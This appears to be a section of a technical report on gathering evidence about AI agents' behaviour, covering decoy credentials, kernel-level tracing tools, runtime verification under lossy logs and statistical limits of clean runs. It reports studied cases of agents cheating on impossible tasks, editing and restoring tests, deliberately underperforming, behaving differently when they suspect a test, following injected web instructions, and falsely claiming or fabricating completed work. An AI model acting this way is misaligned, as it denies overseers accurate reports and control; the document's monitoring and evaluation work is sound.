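An alarm on a decoy password can be triggered when an agent opens the file containing it or when the agent tries to log in with it. The login attempt is much stronger evidence, because an agent that searches every file in a folder for a function name may open the decoy without looking for secrets. The decoy also has to be convincing. *PHANTOM* warns that a skilled attacker will recognise a credential made from a template, since real ones reflect the organisation's own names and settings.

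An untouched decoy is weak evidence of restraint. Ghosh planted a fake credential in a hidden folder for the same 40 runs and told the agent not to read it. No command in any run mentioned the folder, and only one listed hidden files. Ghosh concludes that the model did not look, which is different from finding the credential and leaving it alone. The agent opened the folder in 0 of 40 runs, which is still compatible with a rate of up to 8.8%.

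### Tracing processes and files in the kernel

Linux programs must use system calls, which are requests to the kernel, to open a file, start another program or make a network connection. The kernel is therefore a good place to record these actions, including those that a build script doesn't report to the scaffold.

Many recent recorders use eBPF, a Linux feature for running small programs inside the kernel. An administrator attaches each program to an event, such as the start of a process or the completion of a write. Before the kernel loads the program, a verifier rejects it unless it can confirm that the program will finish, access only valid memory and follow other safety rules. The program then runs every time the event occurs. It can store information between events and send records to an ordinary program outside the kernel for analysis.

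AgentSight uses eBPF to observe both the agent's conversation with its model and its effects on the system. Zheng and colleagues attach eBPF programs to the functions that encrypt outgoing messages and decrypt incoming ones, which lets AgentSight read the text without changing the agent. They also record system events from the agent's process and its descendants. AgentSight then matches each event to a model reply based on whether the process descends from the agent, whether the event came soon after the reply, and whether a file name, address or command in the reply also appears in the event. A second language model checks the combined trace for signs of trouble.

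In one staged test, an agent building a software project followed hidden instructions on a web page and sent a system file to an outside server. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model identified the attack. Zheng and colleagues do not report how often the second model raises false alarms on ordinary work.

In the running example, AgentSight's only useful clue about the configuration file would be that the background process descends from the agent. The model's output contained no mention of the file, and compiling and testing the code would probably take longer than AgentSight's window of at most half a second. If an unrelated program later read the file and acted on it, even that clue would be missing.

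Agent-Warden was built for that case. Instead of matching events afterwards, it marks the agent's process at the start and passes the mark on by four rules. In the running example they work as follows:

1. **Starting a process.** A new process inherits the mark of the process that started it. The build script, the compiler and the background process are therefore all marked.
2. **Writing a file.** A marked process that writes to a file marks the file. The background process marks the configuration file in this way. The mark belongs to the kernel's internal record of the file, so it survives if somebody renames the file.
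3. **Reading a file.** An unmarked process that reads a marked file becomes marked. Suppose that the user's backup script starts a copying program an hour later. The copying program reads the configuration file and receives the mark, although the agent did not start it.
4. **Ending a process.** A marked process that ends passes its mark to its parent. When the copying program finishes, the backup script becomes marked, and so does every file that it writes from then on.

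Cui and colleagues deliberately made the last rule link too much so that they could keep track of helper processes that exist only for a moment. They accept that it will mark some parents that used nothing their child produced. In the example, the backup script's later files may have nothing to do with the agent. In ExecWeave, Wong and Chen instead leave uncertain processes unassigned. Agent-Warden's approach suits an investigator who wants to find everything the agent could have affected, but a count of marked files would exaggerate the agent's influence.

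If the build script ends before the background process, Linux gives that process a new parent, often the system's service manager. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that Agent-Warden may then link the process to this new parent instead of the script. Under the current rules, every service that the manager started afterwards would inherit the mark.

Cui and colleagues tested the rules in a controlled scenario. An agent started a script that wrote a temporary file and renamed it. A separate monitoring script, which the agent had not started, then launched a program to read the renamed file and wrote to its own log. The application-level tracer Langfuse recorded the agent's part but could not connect it to the monitoring script. Each of Agent-Warden's two versions reconstructed the whole chain in all 30 of its runs on each of two types of processor. Because the researchers designed the scenario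 around the rules, the test confirms that the software follows them but does not measure how many false links the rules create in ordinary work.

Agent-Warden does not follow data through network connections, pipes between programs, or files that a program edits by mapping them into memory. If the background process changed the configuration file through memory mapping, the file would stay unmarked. Marks also disappear when the computer restarts or the kernel drops its record of the file from memory.

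Cui and colleagues assume that the kernel is trustworthy and that the agent has not gained control of it. An agent that controlled the kernel could disable the recorder or change what it reports. The assumption is reasonable for most coding tasks but harder to justify in evaluations that ask an agent to break out of its sandbox.

Agent-Warden's mark links activity to the agent but not to a particular request. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) creates a new label each time the agent sends its model an independent prompt, then passes the label between processes, files and network connections. In one test, an agent created a scheduled job that the operating system ran an hour later, and AgentLoupe traced the job's actions back to the prompt responsible. Bao and colleagues argue that AgentSight would miss this connection because the scheduler does not descend from the agent's process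 and the delay is longer than AgentSight's matching window. This follows from AgentSight's design, but they list a direct comparison on such cases as future work.

### From events to reasons

These recorders do not show why a process wrote to a file, and even the link between an event and a tool call is inferred. AgentSight infers it from ancestry, timing and shared words. Agent-Warden and AgentLoupe use explicit rules, but a process that reads a marked file may not use its contents. Bao and colleagues say that a label makes the association "definitive", but acknowledge that they have not measured how often labels spread too far or fail to spread.

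King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, run each agent session in its own container with its own tracer, so every recorded event must belong to that session. They checked this in 30 sessions, running three at a time, and none of the 8,240 events appeared in the wrong log. This shows which session an event came from, but the evaluator still has to work out which model reply led to it.

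King and colleagues used the method to collect kernel events and transcripts from 4,047 sessions, some of which contained one of 12 kinds of attack. They then trained or prompted ten detectors to recognise the attacks from either source or both. In one kind of attack, a tampered tool reads a credential and copies it into a log without reporting this to the agent. Detectors given only application-level evidence had an average AUROC of 0.59 on this attack, close to chance, while those given kernel events reached 0.98. Application-level evidence worked better when planted text in retrieved documents altered the agent's answer, which requires no unusual system calls. The AUROC was then 0.91 with application-level evidence and 0.70 with kernel events. With both sources, the average was above 0.83 for every kind of attack.

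Kernel evidence also reflects the software around the agent. When King and colleagues tested one detector on a different model and scaffold, it performed poorly, with an AUROC of 0.66. They traced the problem to a count of temporary files. The original agent's software created them in every session, whereas the new scaffold often kept that data in memory. An evaluator who compares agents by their system events could easily mistake a difference between scaffolds for a difference in behaviour.

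A judge given more evidence may not use all of it. Setia and colleagues gave one model both the transcript and the tools for inspecting the environment. On OS-Harm, this combined judge made 12.6 tool calls per run, about half the state judge's 24.1, apparently because the transcript already contained an account of what had happened. Using separate judges and flagging a run if either found harm caught 77% of the harms on that benchmark, compared with 69% for the combined judge. This method also flagged 15 of the 86 harmless runs, so an evaluator would need to check the flags.

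### How instruments can change the run

Recorders may affect the behaviour evaluators want to measure. For instance, they use processor time, and the slower environment could push some runs past a time limit, though the measured delays are small.

| Tool | What it does | Added running time | Source of measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSight | Matches model replies to system events | 0.4–4.9% | Zheng and colleagues |
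| AgentSight | Same | 1.7–4.5% | Bao and colleagues |
| Agent-Warden | Passes a mark between processes and files | 0.2–3.5% | Cui and colleagues |
| AgentLoupe | Passes a separate label for each prompt | 4.5–8.0% | Bao and colleagues |

The figures can't be used to rank the tools, because the workloads differ. Cui and colleagues repeated short bursts of process and file operations, while the other two teams timed a coding agent on three tasks. Zheng and colleagues ran each task only three times with AgentSight and three times without, and Bao and colleagues ran theirs five times. In one of Bao and colleagues' comparisons, the task finished 0.1% faster with a recorder than without, so differences of a few tenths of a percent are probably noise. An evaluator can offset delays of this size by extending the time limit.

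A more serious objection is that an agent may notice the instrumentation and realise it is being tested. *Evasive Intelligence* (2026) points out that an agent with ordinary tools may find the harness's files or see a recorder in the list of running processes. Clues can also appear by accident. Dubois and colleagues describe how error messages in AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests, showed the model the full path to the evaluation's files, including a folder called "benchmark", which researchers discovered only later.

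Faults in the environment can also make an agent suspect a test. In *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), which reproduces the July incident in a test environment, the model GLM 5.2 found that a proxy server did not work and concluded that the task was artificial. It then tried methods outside the scope of its task. The study found that agents often suspected a test, but does not present this as the main reason for their behaviour. OpenAI's agents had also recognised a well-known evaluation during the real incident.

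Evaluators can hide recorders by running them outside the agent's sandbox, as Ghosh did with the log of tool calls. King and colleagues' tracer runs inside the container, where an agent could find it. *Evasive Intelligence* recommends running the same tasks with different logging modes and response times and comparing the results. If the agent behaves differently only when a particular recorder is present, that recorder is the likely cause.

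Telling an agent that it is being recorded can greatly change its behaviour. Ghosh logged every session in the same way but varied one sentence in the instructions. On 60 impossible tasks, where any pass was a cheat, Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 22 without a notice and on 6 when the instructions included "This session is recorded". It solved 29 of 30 ordinary tasks in both cases. Since the logging was the same, the notice must have caused the drop in cheating.

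The notice may have worked mainly by reminding the model of a rule, rather than through the threat of being caught. A sentence that told the model not to write special cases for the tests, without mentioning an observer, reduced the number to 1. In another experiment, Ghosh told the agent that one of its tools was unrecorded. The agent cheated on 4 tasks but did not use that tool to write any of the cheats.

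The results come from one model and one kind of task, and notices don't always change behaviour. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) tested whether models admit to using hints when they explain their reasoning. Telling them that someone was observing their reasoning raised the admission rate by 1.1 percentage points, to 21.8%, a difference that could easily be chance. An evaluator who wants to predict behaviour in normal use should therefore give the agent whatever notice it would receive there.

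Intervening during a run changes it most directly. *ActPlane* (2026) describes a system that enforces rules in the kernel, including on actions that a script takes indirectly and a tool-call monitor cannot detect. The system added 1.9–8.4% to running time. It also sends the agent feedback when it enforces a rule, which may lead the agent to try something else. Stopping the run prevents further damage, but the evaluator never learns what the agent would have done next and has to decide how to score an unfinished attempt. *Evasive Intelligence* suggests replacing irreversible actions with harmless simulations so that the run can continue. The simulations have to be convincing, or they give the agent another clue that it is in a test.

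### Cost, privacy and access

Recording events takes fewer resources than interpreting them. King and colleagues collected about 3,500 system events per session, or roughly 14 million in total. AgentSight reduces the volume by discarding events from processes that do not belong to the agent, but this risks losing delayed effects of the agent's actions. Setia and colleagues' state judge cost about 51 cents per run with GPT-4.1 and 4 cents with a DeepSeek model. They suggest using the judge once to find how agents cause harm in a set of tasks, then writing fixed checks that detect those behaviours and cost almost nothing to repeat.

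Detailed records can expose private information. AgentSight reads prompts before encryption and replies after decryption, and both may contain passwords, customer data or confidential code. AgentSight and AgentLoupe also pass the trace to another language model for analysis, which could send the data to another company. Agent-Warden collects less because it records relations between processes and files, not the conversation, but file names can still be sensitive. An evaluator can avoid much of this risk by using invented data in tests, but not when monitoring an agent that does real work.

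Kernel tracing also needs control of the machine. Loading an eBPF program requires administrator-level privileges, and King and colleagues had to give their containers special permission to trace processes. Their method does not cover agents that run directly on a shared computer, agents that were already running before the tracer started, or agents inside desktop applications and code editors.

Outside evaluators often lack this control. If a company offers an agent only through its website, the agent's processes and files are on the company's machines, and an evaluator can see only what the company chooses to share. Redwood Research, for example, relied on OpenAI for the transcripts it received after the Hugging Face incident. An outside evaluator can still instrument any system it gives the agent to use. It could run a test website, mailbox or database for the agent to work with, keep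 the server logs, compare the stored data before and after, and plant a decoy password among the messages.

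## What a record can prove and what it cannot

Evaluators use records to support five kinds of claim: that an event occurred, that an event did not occur, that one event caused another, that the agent intended something, and that the agent would have acted otherwise in other conditions. In the running example, a claim of each kind might be:

1. The background process wrote to the configuration file.
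2. Nothing else outside the project changed.
3. The build script caused the write.
4. The agent did not intend the write.
5. The agent would have avoided the write if it had read the script first.

All five may be true, but no single record supports them all, and the last claim needs more runs.

### That an event occurred

One reliable entry can establish that an event occurred, even if much of the rest of the record is missing. Kirgis and colleagues therefore set a low bar for safety analyses, where a few identified incidents may be all an evaluator needs. One confirmed deletion is enough to show that coding agents sometimes delete databases, but not to estimate how often they do so.

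An entry may prove less than it appears to. The example's transcript shows that the model requested the build command and that the scaffold received a zero in return. It does not show that the command changed any file, and even an explicit success message can be wrong, as in MedAgentBench's simulated hospital records. Telemetry comes closer to the event, but a recorder that logs an operation when a program requests it will also log requests that the kernel refuses. Cui and colleagues attached Agent-Warden's recorders to the point where an operation returns, so a write counts only if the kernel transferred data.

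An end-state check can show that the configuration file differs from an earlier copy. If nothing else was running in the sandbox, the difference is good evidence that something in the run changed the file, but it doesn't show which process did.

### Judging a rule from a trace

A claim that something did not happen is often a claim that an agent kept a rule. Runtime verification is the study of how to check a program against such rules using its trace, the sequence of events or states observed as it runs. An evaluator writes the rule in a formal language, and a monitor program checks the trace against it. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007) point out in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* that this works on a black box, because the monitor needs no model of the program's internals. The verdict covers only the executions that the monitor observes, whereas model checking examines every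 execution that a model of the system allows.

How early a monitor can reach a verdict depends on the rule it checks. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) distinguish two classes of rule. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states, and a property P as the set of executions that satisfy a rule.

A safety property requires that some "bad thing" never happens. If an execution σ violates the property, there is an identifiable point after which nothing can repair the violation. Writing σᵢ for the first i states and β for a continuation:

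if σ ∉ P, there is an i such that σᵢβ ∉ P for every β

"Never write outside the project" is a safety property. An agent violates it the first time it writes outside the project, and restoring the file afterwards does not undo the violation.

A liveness property requires that some "good thing" eventually happens. However badly a partial execution α has gone, the good thing can still follow:

for every α, there is a β such that αβ ∈ P

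"The agent eventually submits an answer" is a liveness property. While the agent is still running, nobody can say that it has broken this rule.

Bauer and colleagues therefore give a monitor three possible verdicts on the trace so far:

- **False:** no continuation satisfies the rule.
- **True:** every continuation satisfies the rule.
- **Inconclusive:** some continuations satisfy the rule and others do not.

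For "never write outside the project", the verdict on a running agent is inconclusive until a forbidden write makes it false. For "ask before paying", the verdict can also become true during a run. It is false if the agent pays without having asked, but if the agent asks first and one approval covers all later payments, it is true whatever the agent does next. This rule has the same form as an example from Bauer and colleagues, in which nothing bad may happen before a program calls its initialisation function.

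Rules of this form can be ambiguous. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property. "Do not pay until you have asked" could mean only "never pay before asking", which is a safety property, or it could also require the agent to ask eventually, which is a liveness property. An agent that neither asks nor pays satisfies the safety part and violates the liveness part. An evaluator who doesn't mind if the agent buys nothing should test only the safety part, which is what "ask before paying" means below.

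For some rules, a monitor can never reach true or false while the agent is running. If an agent must delete every temporary file it creates, for example, it can still comply by deleting the files that remain, or break the rule by creating a new one and leaving it there. *What can we monitor over unreliable channels?* (Kauffman, Havelund and Fischmeister, 2021) describes a finer scale that replaces "inconclusive" with "presumably true" and "presumably false". On that scale, the verdict is presumably false while any temporary file remains and presumably true otherwise.

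The uncertainty about the future disappears when the run ends. Alpern and Schneider represent a finished execution by repeating its final state forever, so only one continuation is possible. A complete and accurate record of a finished run is therefore enough to determine whether the run satisfied both "never write outside the project" and "ask before paying".

A run can continue after the agent's closing message. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) stresses that a monitor at run time observes the beginning of a longer behaviour, not a completed trace. In the running example, the background process may still be working when the agent submits its answer. If the telemetry stops at that point, the verdict on "never write outside the project" could be inconclusive even though the recorder captured everything while it was on.

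### How a gap changes the verdict

Kauffman and colleagues model loss as removing an event from a trace and leaving the rest in order. They call a verdict trustworthy if reaching it on the damaged trace guarantees the same verdict on the original. They show that a verdict that is trustworthy after any single loss is trustworthy after any number of losses. An evaluator can therefore test a rule by checking how one missing event could affect its verdict.

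An incomplete trace can prove that an agent broke the rule "never write outside the project", but not that the agent obeyed it. Removing events from a trace cannot add a write, so any forbidden write the monitor finds did happen. If the monitor finds none, a missing event may have been a forbidden write.

For "ask before paying", a gap in the log can also create a false violation. If an agent asks for approval, receives it and pays, but the log is missing the question, the monitor finds a payment with no question before it and wrongly returns the verdict false. If another agent pays before asking and the log is missing the payment, the run appears to comply. *Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams* (2020) warns of both errors when a monitor treats a damaged trace as complete.

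Kauffman and colleagues find that the only rules unaffected by lost events are those a monitor could never judge true or false, even with a complete record. For other rules, the evaluator has to work out which verdicts to trust. In *Runtime Verification of LTL on Lossy Traces*, Joshi, Tchamgoue and Fischmeister present an algorithm for part of this problem. It determines whether a monitor can soundly judge a rule despite lost events, if the rule is written in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about order in time.

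An evaluator who knows where the gap is can sometimes still reach a verdict. *Uncertainty in runtime verification* (Taleb, Hallé and Khoury, 2023) surveys methods for incomplete traces, some of which fill a gap with every possible replacement. The evaluator can then keep a verdict that is the same for all of them. If the rule is "ask before paying" and the gap comes before the payment, the gap may have contained the question, so the verdict should be inconclusive. If the trace is complete up to the payment and shows no question before it, the verdict is still a violation whatever a later gap contained.

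Knowing which events the recorder cannot lose also helps. Kauffman and colleagues suggest modelling the specific channel, such as one that guarantees delivery of high-priority messages but may drop others. Suppose an agent must ask a question before making a payment, and the harness saves each question to disk before letting the agent continue. A payment with no earlier question in the log is then a real violation. A run that appears to comply is still doubtful, because the log may have lost a payment made before the question.

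Even a log that contains every event may not show whether an agent followed a rule about order. Kauffman and colleagues note that data from a Mars rover arrive out of order, with some low-priority messages days late. Wang, Ayoub and colleagues, in *Runtime Verification of Traces under Recording Uncertainty*, study a recorder that captures values but not their exact times, which can leave a monitor unable to decide whether a rule was followed. An evaluator who combines a transcript with telemetry may have a similar problem if the two recorders used different clocks. If the timestamps of the question and the payment differ by less than the clocks' possible error, the evaluator cannot tell whether the agent followed the rule "ask before paying". Uncertainty about order does not affect a rule such as "never write outside the project".

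Some uncertainty comes from using the wrong kind of record, and collecting more of the same kind will not remove it. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) adds verdicts for monitors that cannot observe everything. One verdict means that the rule is undecided and the monitor will never be able to confirm that it was kept. This fits a monitor that checks "never write outside the project" using only the example's transcript. The monitor could still find a violation if the agent used a dedicated tool to edit a file outside the project, but it could never confirm that the agent kept the rule, because the build script has already run and its writes are not in the transcript.

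### From "none found" to "none occurred"

The argument "no violation was found, so none occurred" depends on three premises. The record must include every relevant event (coverage) and represent each one accurately (fidelity), and the rule or judge must recognise every violation in the record (detection). If all three hold, the conclusion follows for the runs examined.

In the running example, the transcript alone has too little coverage to support the claim that nothing else outside the project changed. Telemetry supports the claim if the recorder started before the first command, logged every kind of write and continued until the last process ended. Recorders that check the system at intervals are less suitable because a short script can start and finish between two checks, as Cui and colleagues point out. A before-and-after comparison of the whole disk supports the claim only for lasting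 changes. Detection can fail even with a perfect log. For example, a rule that looks for writes to three protected folders will miss a write to a fourth.

Evaluators who want to show that an agent did not do something can rely less on the record if they make the action impossible. For example, if the sandbox makes everything outside the project read-only, the claim that the agent changed nothing there depends mainly on whether the restriction worked.

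Clean runs are weaker evidence about what the agent will do in future. Taleb and colleagues stress that the absence of an observed violation does not show that the whole system is correct. It can, however, put a limit on how common violations are. If a proportion p of runs contain a violation, the probability that n independent runs contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives:

p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If an evaluator finds no violations in 1,000 perfectly recorded and checked runs, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is therefore about 0.3%. (Ghosh's bound of 8.8% for 0 in 40 runs is higher than 3/40, or 7.5%, mainly because it comes from a two-sided interval, which allows only a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end.)

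Missed violations raise the bound. Suppose that a violation has a fixed chance of entering the record (the coverage) and that the judge has a fixed chance of flagging it once it is there (the sensitivity). If misses are independent of the violation, the bound becomes:

p ≈ 3/(n × sensitivity × coverage)

With 1,000 runs, a sensitivity of 0.6 and a coverage of 0.9, the bound rises from 0.3% to 3/540, or about 0.56%. The true sensitivity may be lower than the estimate. If the estimate comes from a judge that caught 12 of 20 known violations, its 95% interval runs from about 0.36 to 0.81, and the bound at the lower end is about 0.93%.

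The assumption of independence is doubtful for agents because they can break rules inside scripts, where a transcript has little detail. A recorder may therefore capture 90% of all events but a much smaller share of violations. If coverage of violations is 0.3, the bound in the example is 1.7%. If every violation happens inside a script and the evaluator has only transcripts, coverage is zero and no number of clean runs gives a bound. The formula also has no term for fidelity, so it does not account for an agent that falsifies its log.

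The runs must also resemble the situation the evaluator wants to predict. Running 40 tasks 25 times each gives much weaker evidence about a new task than running 1,000 different tasks once each.

### That one event caused another

The build script started the background process, and the background process wrote to the file. Telemetry can establish this chain by recording which process started which, but that doesn't show whether the write depended on the script. The background process might be a general updater that the agent's edit would have triggered anyway.

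An evaluator can test whether the edit or the script changed the file by taking the exact edit and build command from the transcript and repeating each separately in a fresh copy of the sandbox. If the file changes when only the script runs, and stays the same when only the edit is made, the script caused the write under those conditions. An end-state check is enough to measure the result of each test, although on the original run alone it would have shown only that the file had changed.

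Links that recorders infer, such as Agent-Warden's marks, are weaker evidence than such an experiment, but they help an investigator choose what to test.

Comparing many runs can suggest a cause without proving it. Suppose the configuration file changes in 30 of 40 runs where the agent used the build script and in 3 of 60 runs where it did not. The risk ratio, which divides one rate by the other, is 0.75/0.05, or 15. But agents might use the script more often in projects that contain another program that changes the file. Assigning agents at random to otherwise identical projects with and without the script would remove that difference.

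### Reasoning text as evidence of intent

Evaluators often look for intent in the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts. Kirgis and colleagues consider this text especially important because intent often appears there before it shows in any action. In one of their examples, from Schoen and colleagues (2025), OpenAI's o3 model gave a wrong answer that would have looked like an ordinary mistake without its reasoning text, where it wrote that it should "intentionally answer incorrectly" on physics questions to avoid a penalty for doing too well.

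The argument from such text to intent has four premises:

1. The transcript contains the reasoning text that the model produced, and not just a summary or selection.
2. The text states an aim that the model adopted, and not just an option that it considered.
3. The stated aim guided the action.
4. The aim included the effect in question.

An evaluator can often check the second premise by reading further in the log. Kirgis and colleagues cite another case in which o3 considered underperforming on a test and then answered honestly. A judge that flags every mention of underperformance would count both cases as sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test).

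The third premise is the hardest to establish, because a model can leave out what influenced it or give a reason that played no part. Kirgis and colleagues give examples of revealing text but do not test whether such text reflects what drives the model. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In tests by Bobadilla and colleagues, models disclosed their cheating in 44 of 49 runs. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, models admitted using hints only about 21% of the time when nobody told them that their reasoning was being observed.

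The difference matters most when the text contains no admission. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a hint drove an answer, and the model's explanation does not mention the hint. If models admit using hints 21% of the time and never admit it falsely, the omission lowers the probability only to 44%. With an admission rate of 44 in 49, the probability would fall to 9%.

The two rates come from very different situations. Bobadilla and colleagues' scaffold required a reason for every command, whereas a hint can influence an answer without any separate action for the model to explain. Neither rate can safely be applied to another agent, so an evaluator who wants to treat missing admissions as evidence should measure how often that agent admits to known influences in similar tasks.

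An explicit statement of intent is usually better evidence than silence, particularly when it fits the agent's actions. The evidence is stronger still if the behaviour stops when the evaluator removes the stated reason. For example, if o3 underperforms because it expects a penalty, convincing it that there is no penalty should raise its score.

In the running example, the best evidence about intent is the record of what the agent read. It never read the build script, and nothing it received during the run mentioned the configuration file, so it could hardly have meant to make a change it knew nothing about. This argument does not depend on the reasoning text being faithful. It does require a complete record of what the agent read, including its instructions, and it assumes that the model did not recognise the project from its training data. Even if both conditions hold, the agent may have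 been careless to run a script it had not read.

Actions can also support a claim of intent. In three of Ghosh's runs, the agent edited a test, ran it and then restored it, which is unlikely to have been an accident. The sequence is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to hide the edit, because an agent might also restore a file to leave the project tidy. Telemetry can reveal similar sequences inside scripts.

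### What the agent would have done in other conditions

A record of a single run doesn't show what the agent would have done under different conditions. Even an identical rerun can turn out differently, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose the agent runs the build script 90% of the time, whether or not it has read the script first. An evaluator who compares one run of each kind has a 9% chance of seeing the agent run the unread script and decline to run the script it has read. The evaluator might then wrongly conclude that reading the script caused the agent to decline.

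To test the claim, the evaluator needs many runs in each condition. The evaluator could start one group with the script's text in the prompt and the other without it, keeping everything else the same. The evaluator could also restart runs from the recorded step just before the build command, to remove differences in what the agent did earlier. Transcripts would show how often each group ran the script, and telemetry or end-state checks would show how often the file changed.

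Ghosh's experiment with recording notices used this method. The notice reduced cheating from 22 of the 60 impossible tasks to 6, a difference of 27 percentage points. Treating the two sets of runs as independent gives a 95% interval of roughly 12 to 41 points for the difference. The result supports a claim about how often the agent cheats in each condition, but it does not establish that the notice would have prevented any particular one of the 22 cheats, since the agent might have behaved honestly on a second attempt without a notice.

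To predict an agent's behaviour elsewhere from test results, evaluators need to know which changes in conditions affect it. Patterns across existing trajectories can suggest which changes matter, but the runs often differ in several ways at once. Changing one condition at a time gives a clearer answer, though some conditions are hard to change, such as whether the agent suspects it is being tested.

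For the running example, the records support the five claims as follows.

| Claim | Transcript | Telemetry | End-state check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The background process wrote to the configuration file | No support, because the script printed nothing about the write | Direct support, if the recorder logs completed writes | Shows that the file changed, but not which process changed it |
| Nothing else outside the project changed | No support, because the script's writes are missing | Strong support, if the recorder covered every write until the last process ended | Supports the claim for lasting changes in the places compared |
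| The build script caused the write | Supplies the commands to repeat in an experiment | Links the script to the write through the background process | Can settle the question if the evaluator compares runs with and without the script |
| The agent did not intend the write | Good support, if it contains everything that the agent read | Little support | Little support |
| The agent would have avoided the write if it had read the script first | Over many runs, shows how often the agent ran the script in each condition | Over many runs, shows how often the write occurred in each condition | Over many runs, shows how often the file changed in each condition |

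## When the record and the events disagree

Coverage is the share of a run's events that the log records, and fidelity is the share of the log's entries that match what happened. A log can score high on one and low on the other. Suppose an agent runs ten commands. A log that lists all ten but gives the wrong result for three has full coverage and 70% fidelity. If the log instead lists only seven of the commands, each with the right result, it has 70% coverage and full fidelity.

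Financial auditors also distinguish occurrence (the recorded events happened) from completeness (every event has a record), and Zhao (2026) borrows this distinction in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*.

The running example's transcript is accurate but incomplete. *AgentSpy* (2026) describes a more serious case, in which a single tool call in the trajectory launches a malicious script that steals private keys.

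### Agents that report work they did not do

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents claim to have reviewed files they never read. They gave twelve models five review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service, and asked each agent to report how it had scoped its review. The files fitted within every model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), and the researchers had not broken any tools. A program then searched the transcript for lines that occur in only one file, and counted a file as read if at least one of its lines had reached the model. An agent could therefore pass by reading one such line from each file.

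In 774 of the 1,140 runs (67.9%), the agent left at least one file unread. A judge model sorted the reports from those runs. The agent explicitly claimed a complete review in 409, did not mention the gap in 213, and disclosed it in 152. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read every file.

The ranking of models depends on whether silence counts as misleading. Grok 4.6 made an explicit false claim in 10% of its incomplete runs, compared with 59% for Claude Opus 5. But Grok usually did not mention the unfinished work. It disclosed it in 24% of its incomplete runs, compared with 41% for Opus.

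An incomplete record can make a true report look false. Some agents had delegated their reading to sub-agents, and the command-line programs store sub-agent activity in different ways. Smyth and colleagues therefore collected the sub-agents' records before measuring anything. Without those records, a file that a sub-agent had read would have counted as unread.

False reports are also common in ordinary work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, sampled 435 reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 (37%). Unfaithful claims include those that go further than the agent's records support, so some of the 162 reports may have been true. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies users' complaints and counts 679 in which an agent misdescribed its own actions.

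Yang and colleagues also studied 395 claims that agents made and then withdrew or corrected after users challenged them. They could classify 339, and 69% of those overstated success. For the other 56, the records did not show the state of the work, even though the agent had admitted a problem. Nobody can measure the fidelity of a report when the other records have no relevant entries.

Advani found that the share of failed customer-service runs in which the agent falsely claimed success ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. Agents made such claims in 45% of failed airline tasks and 48% of failed retail tasks, but only 3% of failed telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can check the result independently. The tasks also differ in other ways, so this check may not fully explain the lower telecom rate.

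Some agents fabricate evidence as well as falsely reporting success. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception under pressure, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its query quota during a mailbox clean-up without deleting anything, then reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. GLM 5.3 FlashX made up tool outputs and return numbers for an Amazon order after its real requests failed.

A benchmark that scores only the final answer can miss fabricated tool results. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) points out that an invented tool result and an honest report of failure get the same mark if both lead to a wrong answer. Evaluators can detect the clearest cases with a rule from *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026). The rule labels a run as fabricated if the step logs contain no tool output but the final answer asserts a result from a tool.

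Developers now test for such claims themselves. According to Smyth and colleagues, the reports Anthropic publishes with its Claude 5 models, called system cards, include scores for "false completion claims". OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in its coding traffic.

Yang and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to build a detector that compares each claim in a report with the transcript that precedes the report. On 419 reports, its macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful reports) was 93%, about 13 points higher than when they simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims. Because the detector checks reports only against transcripts, it could accept a false report if the transcript contains the same falsehood.

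### False entries that the agent did not invent

A transcript can mislead even when the agent is honest. In MedAgentBench, for example, the transcript accurately records the success messages even though no hospital record changed. *SilentProbe* (2026) describes a less obvious failure, the "silent drop", in which a tool returns a plausible answer that violates a condition in the request. A search for flights under £200 might return more expensive ones without an error message.

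In one case from Yang and colleagues, a developer's program was failing because database tables were missing. An agent added calls to a routine meant to create tables and reported that the tables would now exist. But the routine discarded every database command because each piece of text it processed began with a comment. The developer restarted the server and saw the same errors.

Such failures can start outside the tool. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) recommends examining the whole path from the agent to the tool, including the wrapper code and programming interface.

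The scaffold can introduce errors too. *Hearsay* (2026) examined 395 records written by agent scaffolds, which it calls harnesses, and found 33 that would mislead a reader. In 27 of these, the scaffold SWE-agent had dropped tool calls, 55 in total, which reduced the records' coverage. The study also found a fidelity problem, in which scaffold text, such as a timeout message, was stored as if the model had written it.

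When a conversation becomes too long for the model, a scaffold may replace the earlier part with a summary. If the harness saves only the shortened version, an evaluator cannot check the summary against the original. Two of the misleading records in *Hearsay* came from another coding scaffold, aider, and lacked the output of a summarisation step.

Sub-agents cause a similar problem, because the main agent may receive only a summary of their work. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic acknowledging that Opus 5 can pass on sub-agents' claims without verifying them. Evaluators can preserve the evidence by saving the original messages and each sub-agent's transcript alongside the summaries.

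Someone can also alter an accurate log entry later, and an agent can do this itself if its tools have access to the transcript. Falsified tool records played a part in the Hugging Face incident.

### Checking against a record the agent cannot write to

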